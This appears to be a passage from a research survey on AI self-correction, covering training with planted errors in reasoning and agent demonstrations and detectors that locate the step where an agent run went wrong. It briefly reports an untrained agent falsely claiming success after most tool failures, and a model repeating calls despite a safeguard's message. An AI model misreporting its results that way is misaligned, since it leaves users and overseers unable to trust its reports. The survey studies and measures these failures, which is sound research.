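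This makes it easy to produce mistakes with guaranteed corrections. Before each step of a correct solution, a program inserts a false start with probability p. The false start names a quantity that can't be calculated yet and ends with a marker meaning "go back". The program may insert several in a row, so at p = 0.5 there is an average of one false start per step. Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on this text, using the same number of tokens for each, so models with more false starts in their data trained on fewer problems.

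| Probability of a false start | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% |

Results improved across this whole range as the training text included more mistakes. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, which were longer than the training maximum of 15 operations. On one set of problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%.

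Training on this text rarely led the model to make more mistakes. At p = 0.2 it retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem. A correct step was still the most likely continuation at every point, and the false starts were spread over many quantities, so no single mistake became probable. For the same reason, loss masking made almost no difference (97.7% with it and 97.5% without it at p = 0.5).

Detecting mistakes was much easier than correcting them. Even when a model had been trained only on flawless solutions, a simple classifier could predict from its internal activations whether a quantity was ready to calculate. The classifier was 99% accurate overall, but only about 60% accurate on the model's actual mistakes. Ye and colleagues used it to make the model back up and try again whenever it detected an error, which raised accuracy on a set of hard problems only from 78% to 80%. Training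 on retractions raised it to about 95%.

They also found that the skill was hard to add later. They took a model trained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned it on retractions with LoRA, a lightweight method that trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy barely improved, and with the smallest LoRA settings it got worse. Updating all the weights worked but took as much computation as training on retractions from the start.

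These mistakes are all of one kind, and the model retracts each one before calculating anything from it, so the detection delay is zero, which is rare in an agent's work. *RetrySQL* applies the same format to writing database queries, but the idea doesn't work everywhere. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did not learn to correct themselves after fine-tuning on multiplication and sudoku solutions. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by an exclamation of recognition and the correct step. More elaborate ways of choosing where to put the errors didn't help.

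### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the "3" appears as the start of the model's own reply. The blind spot measures how much worse the model does in the second case:

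blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in its own text) / P(right final answer | error in the user's text)

A value of 0 means the model corrects both equally well, and 1 means it never corrects the error in its own text. The average across 14 open-source models without long reasoning was 0.645. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. Words such as "wait" and "hold on" are almost absent from the example answers used to fine-tune ordinary assistants, but the typical example in two datasets written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170 of them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematical errors even though over 98% of those examples weren't about mathematics.

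That fine-tuning used LoRA, which had failed for Ye and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that their models had not been trained on any corrections before fine-tuning, whereas Llama's training data had included many examples of people correcting each other, so it only had to learn to do the same with its own text. The two experiments also measured different things, and a model can get better at fixing an obvious planted error without getting better at hard problems.

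The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss their own errors in practice. Tsui planted most of the errors, and a model that would never write 1 + 1 = 3 knows enough to correct it. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and showed them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So the models usually missed their errors whether the text was presented as their own or as someone else's, and prompting them to look again may not be enough.

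It is also unclear whether the blind spot depends on who wrote the error. In the test, the model starts a new turn after an error in the user's message but continues the same turn after an error in its own text, so the test can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of starting a new turn. An agent usually starts a new turn after every action, so its blind spot could be smaller. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work on self-correction gives no formal account of why writing an error makes a model less likely to detect it.

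### When a weaker model corrects more

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) compared three models on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Each model then tried to correct its wrong answers.

| Model | First answer right | Errors | Corrected in one revision | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6 (20.0%) |
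| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 90 (60.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 114 (67.9%) |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The evidence for this is weak after one revision. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could plausibly be between 6% and 35%, a range that includes the other two results. The gap after three rounds is too large to be due to chance, but the test included only wrong answers. This favors a model that keeps changing its answer, because it gets several tries and has no correct answers that it could make wrong.

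Li suggests that the errors stronger models still make are "deeper" (a different idea from error depth). Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. These shares are rough because the models labelled their own errors. Still, Li's explanation agrees with the one Hu and colleagues gave for GPT 5.5's rescue rate on desktop tasks.

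After one revision, DeepSeek still ended up with the fewest wrong answers, at 25, compared with 105 for Claude 3 Haiku and 123 for GPT-3.5.

Noticing errors didn't predict fixing them either. GPT-3.5 judged 81.5% of its wrong solutions to be wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10.1%, yet Haiku corrected slightly more in one revision. Haiku may have fixed errors just by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's score could also partly reflect a tendency to call any answer wrong, since Li tested only wrong answers.

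### What the setting leaves out for agents

A revised maths answer replaces the old one, but an agent's actions change files and accounts, and those changes remain when it tries again. For example, the agent that left a stray process holding port 2222 couldn't get the port back by writing a better launch command. In Ye and colleagues' training text, a single marker cancels a mistake completely, which isn't possible once an agent has sent an email or made a duplicate payment. A model trained only to revise answers never has to work out what its first attempt changed or whether trying again is safe.

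In another respect agents have it easier, because they get outside feedback such as a failed test or an error message. The model in a two-turn maths episode gets no such feedback, and Kumar and colleagues describe correction without it as substantially harder. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents in long tasks, likewise concludes that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without external grounding. An agent that can run a test and read the output may therefore still be able to learn to recover, despite the poor results on intrinsic self-correction. But an agent has to decide for itself when to stop and check, whereas SCoRe always prompts the model at the same point.

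One difficulty in both settings is that the model still sees its first attempt when it makes the second. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. The open models' accuracy on competition maths was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than without a previous solution. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one set of problems, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by at most 4 points. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect.

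To study how a wrong solution influences new ones, Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could measure how similar two solutions were. After seeing a wrong solution, models rejected its answer but kept part of its approach, producing new solutions that were structurally closer to it than the ones they found on their own.

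Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch whenever it judged a solution to be wrong, and its score on the same set of problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. That was still below the 51.9% it achieved without seeing a wrong solution, and on another set it gained only 2 points. It also got worse at using correct solutions. Starting from scratch is an even less complete remedy for an agent. Ignoring the failed attempt helped Letta's agents too, but it doesn't undo the changes that attempt made to the environment.

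## Planting faults in training demonstrations

Good demonstrations contain few errors, so researchers who want to teach recovery by demonstration often plant the errors themselves. They can put a fault in three places:

- **The agent's action.** The model producing the demonstration runs a wrong command on purpose, then has to deal with the result.
- **The tool's response.** The agent acts correctly, but the tool times out or returns bad data.
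- **The recorded trajectory.** Someone edits a finished run to add a mistake that never happened.

Where the fault is planted affects what a model can learn. A wrong command can damage files, so the demonstration may have to include the clean-up. After a timeout there is usually nothing to clean up, and the agent has to choose between trying again, using another tool and giving up. Editing the record of a finished run takes the least work because nobody has to run the task again, but the added mistake has no effect on later steps. In all three cases the researchers know where the fault is, so they can also use its location as a label for training error detectors.

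### Deliberate mistakes in a real terminal

Zhu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TermiGen*, plant wrong actions in demonstrations of command-line tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 works on each task in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Each turn goes like this:

1. A random draw decides whether the turn should contain an error, with probability 0.2.
2. On an error turn, Claude writes a plausible mistake from one of five categories: misreading the situation, getting a command wrong, assuming that a missing tool exists, ignoring a requirement, or skipping a check before finishing. On any other turn, it tries to advance the task.
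3. A critic model checks the step. A planted mistake has to look plausible and trigger informative feedback, such as an error message. If the step fails this check, Claude rewrites it.
4. The container runs the command, so the feedback and any damage are real.
5. On the next turn without a planted error, Claude has to diagnose the failure and correct it.

With a 0.2 chance of a planted error on each turn, a 25-turn run contains 25 × 0.2 = 5 planted errors on average. Each of its 24 pairs of neighbouring turns has a 0.2² = 0.04 chance of containing two errors, so about one pair per run does (24 × 0.04 = 0.96). In those cases Claude makes a second mistake before it has repaired the first. The full dataset has 3,291 runs averaging 25.5 turns, so it contains roughly 17,000 planted errors.

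In one example, the task is to find a password that satisfies the constraints in a file, using the solver CVC5. The planted mistake is to run CVC5 with ordinary options. The solver rejects the file because it doesn't recognise the symbol ">=". Claude works out that the file declares a type of logic without integer arithmetic, and reruns the solver with an option that overrides the declaration. An agent could easily have made this mistake by accident, and Claude's reasoning before the wrong command gives no hint that the mistake is deliberate.

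The critic requires informative feedback, so it probably rejects many errors that leave no visible sign. Overlooking a requirement and skipping a check are both among the five categories, but they often produce no error message. These oversights caused most of the failures in the terminal runs described earlier.

### How much the planted errors helped

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different versions of the data and tested it on Terminal-Bench 1.0.

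| Training data | Runs | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5% |
| Real execution, no planted errors | 800 | 21.8% |
| Simulated output, planted errors | 800 | 22.5% |
| Real execution, planted errors | 800 | 25.0% |
| Same, only runs that passed every test | 2,040 | 25.0% |
| Same, only runs that passed at least half the tests | 2,696 | 26.3% |
| Same, all runs | 3,291 | 31.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary demonstrations. The first 800 raised the pass rate by 17.3 points, and planting errors added 3.2. The comparison behind the second figure holds the number of demonstrations constant, but those with planted errors are probably longer, which would give the model more text to learn from. The 3.2-point gain is also uncertain because the final model's score has a spread of ±1.8 points over three test runs, and Zhu and colleagues give no spread for the models trained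 on 800 demonstrations.

A higher pass rate doesn't prove that the model recovers more often, since it may make fewer errors. Zhu and colleagues describe one task in which the trained model repaired a failed mathematical proof over several attempts. But they compare the trained model with the untrained one, so training on ordinary demonstrations might have produced the same behaviour.

Real execution raised scores by 2.5 points over simulated output, in which a language model invented each command's result. When Claude audited 50 of the simulated runs, it found false output in 26% of them. About half of these errors were harmless-looking confirmations from commands that normally print nothing. Another 35% misrepresented how the terminal behaves, for example by giving the wrong cause for a permission error. Such errors are especially harmful in recovery data because they teach the model to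 apply the wrong fix.

Keeping runs that failed some or all of their tests raised the pass rate from 25.0% to 31.3%. Even failed runs contain errors that Claude repaired, so they may well teach recovery. But including them also made the dataset 61% larger and probably added harder tasks, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Training on a random 2,040 of the 3,291 runs would have kept the size constant.

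Size may not be the whole explanation, though. The model had already reached 25.0% with 800 runs, and training on 2,040 successful runs did no better. The paper doesn't report how many of the 800 were successful, so this is only weak evidence that the failed runs added something that more successful runs would not.

### Faults in the tool's response

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, plant failures in runs from ToolBench, a collection of tasks in which agents call online services. They use seven classes of failure:

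- a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- missing or invalid arguments
- a call that fails
- incomplete output
- invalid output
- faulty reasoning between calls
- mishandling of an earlier error

The typical planted fault is a timeout, a server error, a garbled response or a rejected password, though some planted faults are the agent's own mistakes.

The pipeline cuts each run off at the failure, and GPT-5 writes a recovery from there. GPT-5 uses a dictionary of more than 55 failures and their remedies, which Vuddanti and colleagues compiled from sources such as developer forums and software documentation. The pipeline produced over 50,000 annotated runs, and about 80% of them include a failure. The rest show tasks going smoothly, so that the model keeps its ability to use tools normally.

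When the trained agent meets an error at run time, the system retrieves the most similar failure from the dictionary and carries out the remedy listed there. The remedy for an overloaded server is to wait and retry at growing intervals, while the remedy for an invalid key that the agent can't replace is to stop and report the problem.

The table shows recovery rates on PaladinEval, the paper's own test. The last column is the average number of steps per completed task, calculated from the paper's efficiency scores.

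| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful runs | PALADIN without retrieval | PALADIN | Steps, untrained → PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% | 2.1 → 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% | 3.2 → 2.8 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% | 2.4 → 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% | 2.3 → 3.1 |

Retrieval accounts for 15 to 31 points of these results. Without it, three of the models still recovered far more often than after training on successful runs, but Llama did no better. Vuddanti and colleagues also tested agents that relied on a critic model and a ready-made list of remedies. These agents recovered from between 63.4% and 89.9% of failures, and on every model they beat PALADIN without retrieval. So a good list of remedies may improve recovery more than the training does.

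The high scores call for some caution because GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools in the test and graded the results against guidelines on how to recover. A model can therefore score well by learning GPT-5's preferred responses. "Recovery" here can also include giving up properly, which may be why trained Gemma recovered from 89.7% of failures but completed only 78.4% of tasks. Giving up properly is still better than falsely claiming success, which untrained Gemma did after 71% of failures. PALADIN reduced that to about 17%.

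Vuddanti and colleagues report that the skill carries over to errors outside the dictionary. But nearly all their figures for this are identical to those from the main test, so it isn't clear that they come from a separate experiment. The tasks also take only about three steps, so the results show little about recovery in long tasks.

Random tool faults can also misrepresent an agent's skill. An agent that blindly retries looks skilled if the fault happens to disappear on the next call, and a sensible agent may fail if the fault persists. To address this, *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets in advance what each training episode requires. In some episodes retrying can work, in others the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest no route is left and the agent should hand the problem to a person. In addition, up to 40% of ordinary calls suffer one of nine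 random faults. Six of these come with an error signal, and the other three silently return incomplete, outdated or false data.

Here the model learns by reinforcement rather than from demonstrations. At run time, it also has a memory containing alternative tools, recovery rules, and estimates of how often each kind of error was recoverable. The table shows how many of 402 unseen customer-service tasks Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B completed with faults present, using the original set of tools.

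| Setup | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| Trained, no memory | 26.4% | 37.4% |
| Untrained, with memory | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Trained, with memory | 40.8% | 41.4% |

As with PALADIN, run-time advice helped more than training, but the memory had an unfair advantage because it could learn from the official result of each test task before the next one began. An agent in real use seldom gets such prompt and reliable feedback. Even with the best setup, the smaller model scored far below the 64.3% it achieved untrained when no tools failed.

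### Mistakes written into the record

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) shows that planting a mistake in a finished run takes little work. Suppose an expert looks up a customer, gets her ID and then requests her order. Before the order request, the method inserts a wrong call, a made-up response that the tool found nothing, and a sentence of recovery reasoning. The wrong call always uses a tool that the agent has.

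The correct next action is the same with or without the inserted mistake, so the model only has to ignore the mistake and doesn't learn to undo its effects. Learning to ignore mistakes may still be useful, since an earlier wrong answer can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested this on question answering by adding errors to the context during reinforcement learning. When models later saw mistakes in their own earlier replies, this training increased accuracy by 43% compared with the same training without errors.

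Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, take the mistakes from failed runs that the learner has already produced. Their main test is ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The learner is GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, which starts from 42 expert demonstrations and then plays 4,000 episodes. The method pairs a failed run with a successful one that had the same goal, and merges them:

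1. Compare the two lists of actions, as a programmer would compare two versions of a file.
2. Keep every action from the successful run, in order.
3. Insert the actions that appear only in the failed run, each followed by the game's standard failure message, "Nothing happens".
4. Cut the merged run off where the successful one ended.

For example, the goal might be to clean a butter knife and put it on the dining table. In the successful run, the agent takes the butter knife from the table, washes it and puts it back. In the failed run, it goes to the countertop and takes an ordinary knife. In the merged run, the agent goes to the countertop but is told that nothing happened, then continues to the sink with the butter knife.

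Merging a pair takes less than a second and requires no further play. In one case it produced 2,468 new runs from 1,426 failures and 1,962 successes. *AgentHER* (2026) instead keeps a failed run's actions and rewrites the goal to match what the agent achieved.

The merged runs are partly fictional. The agent in the failed run may have picked up the ordinary knife, but the merged record shows the attempt failing. Because the inserted actions appear to change nothing, the learner only practises continuing after an ineffective action. The method also needs an environment with a recognisable failure message.

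| Training | Familiar scenes | New scenes | Familiar scenes, human wording | New scenes, human wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 76% | 68% | 35% | 37% |
| Failed actions given no weight | 82% | 76% | 39% | 44% |
| Same, plus more training on successful runs | 85% | 76% | 44% | 48% |
| Same, plus training on successful and merged runs | 87% | 78% | 51% | 55% |

Repeating the successful runs did nearly as well on goals with standard wording, so extra training may explain most of the final row's advantage over the second. The merged runs made a clearer difference, 7 points, when people had written the goals in their own words. Kruengkrai and Yoshino measured task success, not recovery, so the merged runs may have helped by adding variety rather than by teaching recovery. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, merging raised the average score in new scenes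 by only 0.8 points out of 100.

Editing a demonstration can also weaken recovery if it removes the failure. In *MAGMA-GEN*, Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan a simulated robot's actions. Replacing failed expert runs with corrected ones raised task success from 7.3% to 12.9%, but recovery from planted faults, such as failed grasps, fell from 12.5% to 5.0%.

### Whether the model also learns the mistake

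Loss masking can keep a model from learning the planted mistakes, but not every method uses it:

| Method | Place of the fault | Does training teach the model to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Agent's action | Apparently yes |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Mostly the tool's response | Not for tool faults, but apparently yes for the agent's own mistakes |
| Chen and colleagues | Tool's response | No, because the model copies no demonstrations |
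| *Agentic-DPO* | Recorded trajectory | No, the correct step is the target |
| Kruengkrai and Yoshino | Recorded trajectory | No, inserted actions have zero weight |

Zhu and colleagues don't describe any masking. They trained with LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning library that by default trains on more than just the latest turn, according to its *Arguments* page. Unless they changed this default or removed the planted errors some other way, about a fifth of the actions the model learned to imitate were deliberate mistakes.

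Vuddanti and colleagues train on whole trajectories and give extra weight to the recovery steps. Training on the whole trajectory does no harm when the fault is a timeout, because the agent's call was correct and the fault is in the tool's reply. When the fault is a call to a tool that doesn't exist, the model can still learn the bad call despite the extra weight on recovery.

Masking made almost no difference in Ye and colleagues' maths experiments, but it seems to matter more for agents. *SWE-Lego* (2026) masks the mistakes that experts make naturally while fixing software, and reports a gain of over 2 points. It finds these mistakes by searching for error messages, but doesn't mask errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, since a good engineer causes those on purpose. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) masks faulty turns in the same way for agents that analyse satellite images. When Kruengkrai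 and Yoshino trained on merged runs without masking the failed actions, success in familiar scenes fell from 87% to 81%.

The difference may arise because the mistakes Ye and colleagues used were too varied for any one of them to become likely, whereas a plausible wrong command may already be close to what the model would choose.

### Invented errors and the learner's own

The main objection to planted faults is that they may not resemble the learner's own errors. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) adds that data prepared in advance stays the same while the learner's errors change during training. Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models to correct their own maths answers.

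In TermiGen, the planted errors may differ from Qwen's even at the start of training, because Claude has to guess what the weaker model would get wrong. Zhu and colleagues argue that planting makes the errors more varied. In ordinary demonstrations, about half the errors were failures to do a final check. But Claude produced those demonstrations too, so the comparison doesn't show that the planted errors resemble Qwen's.

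The objection is weaker for tool faults, since a timeout looks the same whichever model made the call. The planted faults may occur at an unrealistic rate, but Chen and colleagues found that their trained agent with memory stayed at least 9 points ahead of the untrained one even when 95% of calls worked normally.

Researchers can also plant errors that they have seen the learner make. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a customer-support model repeated a tool call after an empty result in about 5–7% of cases, even when a safeguard returned a message saying that the call had already been made. The remedy was to find demonstrations with an empty result, insert two more identical calls and add the safeguard's exact message. The repeated calls were masked, and the model was trained either to end the conversation or to continue as the teacher originally did.

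Some direct evidence supports using the student's own mistakes. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) restarted four trained versions of Qwen3-14B from the same histories, each containing an error by the original model. The version trained on the student's mistakes and a teacher's corrections repaired the most errors and completed the most tasks. When tasks were started fresh, training on the teacher's runs gave better results than training on the student's, but after an error the two did about equally well.

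None of those versions trained on planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse planted errors would be. On Terminal-Bench, where the model faces its own errors, planting errors in the training data still appeared to raise the score by 3.2 points. To settle the question, someone would have to train one model on planted errors and another on the same number of its own errors, with the same teacher correcting both.

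## Training a model to find the faulty step

Planted faults can also be used to train a model to find errors instead of repairing them. Each planted fault comes with a label for the faulty step, so experts don't have to do the slow work of reading the whole log to find it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used benchmark of agent failures with hand-labelled steps, which contains only 184 runs.

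Researchers can use labels from planted faults to train a separate model, called a detector, to read a run and identify the faulty step. The detector takes no actions, so it can be trained without a virtual machine, and even a 100-step run becomes a short episode, though the detector still has to read all of it. A program can score each attempt by comparing the detector's answer with the label.

### What counts as the faulty step

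A failed run often contains several things that look wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, follow Who&When in singling out the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. Let Ω be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Let R(τ, t, a′ₜ) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t of trajectory τ with a corrected action a′ₜ and running everything after it again. In a failed run, the decisive error is at step

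t* = min { t : Ω(R(τ, t, a′ₜ)) = 1 }

(The equation in the paper swaps success and failure, but its text and algorithm use this version.)

Suppose a user asks an agent for the shipping cost of order 8841, placed in March 2024.

| Step | What the agent does | What it sees | Would a correction rescue the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | Order tables for 2023 and 2024 | Nothing to correct |
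| 2 | Opens the 2023 table | The table loads normally | Yes |
| 3 | Keeps only the March orders | 212 orders | Nothing to correct |
| 4 | Searches for order 8841 | "Order not found" | Nothing to correct |
| 5 | Tells the user that the order doesn't exist | The run ends | Yes, if it opens the 2024 table instead |

The failure becomes visible at step 4, two steps after the agent opened the wrong table. A correction at either step 2 or step 5 would rescue the run, and under the definition the earlier one is the faulty step. A detector that looks for the most obvious sign of trouble would flag step 4, where the agent did nothing wrong. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem "downstream contamination".

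In a similar real case from *AgenTracer*, an agent fetched a sales file with the wrong date at step 2, and the mistake only became apparent at step 11. An untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a code error at step 6.

The definition also depends on how much help a correction may give. If a correction at step 1 were allowed to open the 2024 table straight away, that step would be decisive, and so would the first step of almost any other run. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for the smallest correction that fixes the local error without giving away the solution. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instead tells its judge model to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still went wrong.

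### AgenTracer

Zhang and colleagues collected runs from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. The tasks covered coding, maths and general assistance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, helped to label the runs in two ways:

- **Failed runs.** DeepSeek-R1 sees the run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it proposes a correction, and the system reruns the rest of the task. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label.
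- **Successful runs.** DeepSeek-R1 corrupts the action at a randomly chosen step, and the system reruns the rest. If the run now fails, that step becomes the label.

Together, the two methods produced over 2,000 labelled runs. Planting can produce a label with a single rerun, while searching through a failed run takes a rerun for every step up to the decisive error.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on these runs with a variant of GRPO. The reward for each answer is

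R = F × (0.5 × exp(−d²/2) + 0.5 × A)

where F is 1 if the answer has the required format, A is 1 if it names the right agent, and d is the distance in steps between its answer and the decisive error. The exponential term is 1 for the exact step, 0.61 for a neighbouring step and 0.14 for a step two away. A detector that blamed step 4 instead of step 2, but named the right agent, would earn 0.57. This partial credit is useful in GRPO, because a group in which every answer is wrong can still contain differences to learn from.

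The table shows how often each model identified the exact faulty step without seeing the correct solution. The last three columns come from the paper's own data.

| Model | Who&When, automated systems | Who&When, hand-built system | Coding | Maths | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.9% | 3.4% | 11.0% | 26.6% | 25.7% |
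| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5% | 6.9% | 10.2% | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 19.0% | 11.0% | 46.0% | 29.8% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% | 18.9% | 57.6% | 35.6% |

Training turned a small model that almost always failed on Who&When into AgenTracer-8B, which does about as well there as Claude Sonnet 4. AgenTracer-8B led by one run on the 58 hand-built runs, and Claude led by about two on the 126 automated ones. AgenTracer-8B's larger leads were on runs labelled by the paper's own pipeline, which also labelled its training data.

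General models have since improved, although the newer tests used a slightly different set-up from Zhang and colleagues'. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the same 126 automated runs, and the model found the decisive step in 45.2% of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%, so even recent models miss about half of these errors.

A diagnosis can be useful without being exact. Zhang and colleagues gave three multi-agent systems AgenTracer-8B's reasoning about their failed runs to use in their next attempt, over three rounds. Performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2%. CRITIC, an older feedback method that here used GPT-4.1, made one system worse by up to 5.5%, so extra attempts don't guarantee a gain. However, the researchers didn't compare these results with retrying without advice. The systems also used the diagnosis in a new attempt, which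 is easier than continuing from the state a failed run leaves behind.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, planted faults on a larger scale, also in multi-agent systems:

1. Collect successful runs, with the agents' randomness switched off so that a later failure should come from the tampering.
2. Choose one or more agents and assign each an error type, such as skipping a check or withholding information from another agent. The 14 types come from a study of natural failures.
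3. Have a language model either alter what the agent reads before it acts or replace its output with a faulty one.
4. Keep the run only if it now fails.

This produced 9,533 failures. Each label gives the faulty agents and their error types but not the faulty step, so a detector trained on these labels learns a coarser skill than AgenTracer-8B does.

Kong and colleagues tested their detectors on planted faults and on the natural failures in Who&When. The F1 scores below, out of 100, fall when a detector misses a fault or reports one wrongly.

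| Model | Faulty agent, planted | Faulty agent, natural | Error type, planted | Error type, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 35.8 | 49.9 | 20.2 | 1.6 |
| Same, fine-tuned on Aegis | 76.5 | 51.1 | 27.5 | 9.9 |
| Same, reinforcement learning on Aegis | 49.7 | 54.4 | 21.2 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI's o3, untrained | 40.3 | 53.1 | 22.4 | 14.9 |

Fine-tuning improved the model's ability to name the faulty agent by 40.7 points on planted faults but by only 1.3 points on natural ones. After two passes through the data, scores on planted faults kept rising while scores on the natural faults in Who&When fell. Kong and colleagues stopped at two passes for this reason, so they used Who&When to tune the method as well as to test it.

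On planted faults, reinforcement learning helped less than fine-tuning with naming both the faulty agent and the error type. On natural failures, it helped more with naming the agent but less with naming the error type. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B gained 1.5 points at naming the faulty agent on planted faults and 15.2 points on natural ones, from 37.9 to 53.1. Some of that gain may not come from better error detection, since early in training the model often ran out of space before answering.

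One reason for poor transfer is that planting faults can leave traces. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real coding runs by changing which earlier step a later one depended on. A rule that only checked for an inconsistency left by the editing could find these faults perfectly. A detector trained on such data could learn to spot the editing without getting better at finding mistakes.

Natural failures can also provide training data. SOAP, a method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, uses failed runs with no step labels. It looks for steps whose internal representations in a language model are unusual, then assigns some of the blame to earlier steps that the model attended to when processing the unusual ones. With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of the automated Who&When runs they tested and 34.5% of the hand-built ones. StepFinder, a detector trained on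 planted faults, found it in 15.9% and 13.3%, respectively.

That comparison overstates the case against planting faults, because SOAP used some labelled Who&When runs to choose its settings. The method in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns only from successful runs and did about as badly as StepFinder (16.7% and 10.1%), so planted faults may not explain StepFinder's poor results.

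### Uncertain labels and multiple causes

Labels from corrected runs can be wrong, because a rerun can succeed by luck. AgenTracer's procedure tries one correction per step and stops at the first success. Suppose the decisive error is at step 10, and each rerun from an earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. The search then has about a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of stopping before it reaches step 10.

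A planted fault avoids this problem because its location is known exactly. But if the rerun involves any randomness, the run may fail because of a later, unrelated mistake, in which case the label misidentifies the cause of the failure even though it locates the planted fault correctly.

Some failed runs have no decisive error. Suppose the user in the earlier example had also asked for a change of address, and the agent had typed the wrong postcode. Correcting one mistake would leave the other in place, unless the agent happened to choose the right table on the rerun after its postcode was corrected. Either mistake is enough to make the task fail, but neither passes the counterfactual test. AgenTracer's procedure does not label such runs, so its training data over-represent failures with one clear cause.

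Long tasks often fail without one clear cause. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people label more than 2,500 runs in software, terminal and science tasks. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. In the other failed runs, the annotators marked the first mistake, judged by what the agent knew at the time. Two annotators usually agreed on the step (κ = 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Yeh and colleagues allow for multiple causes by having their detector return a set of steps.

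The best of six large models found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Rahman and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter detector, Scout, on 1,904 of the labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than the large models. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, a gain that came from discarding bad runs rather than repairing them.

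### Noticing the error in time

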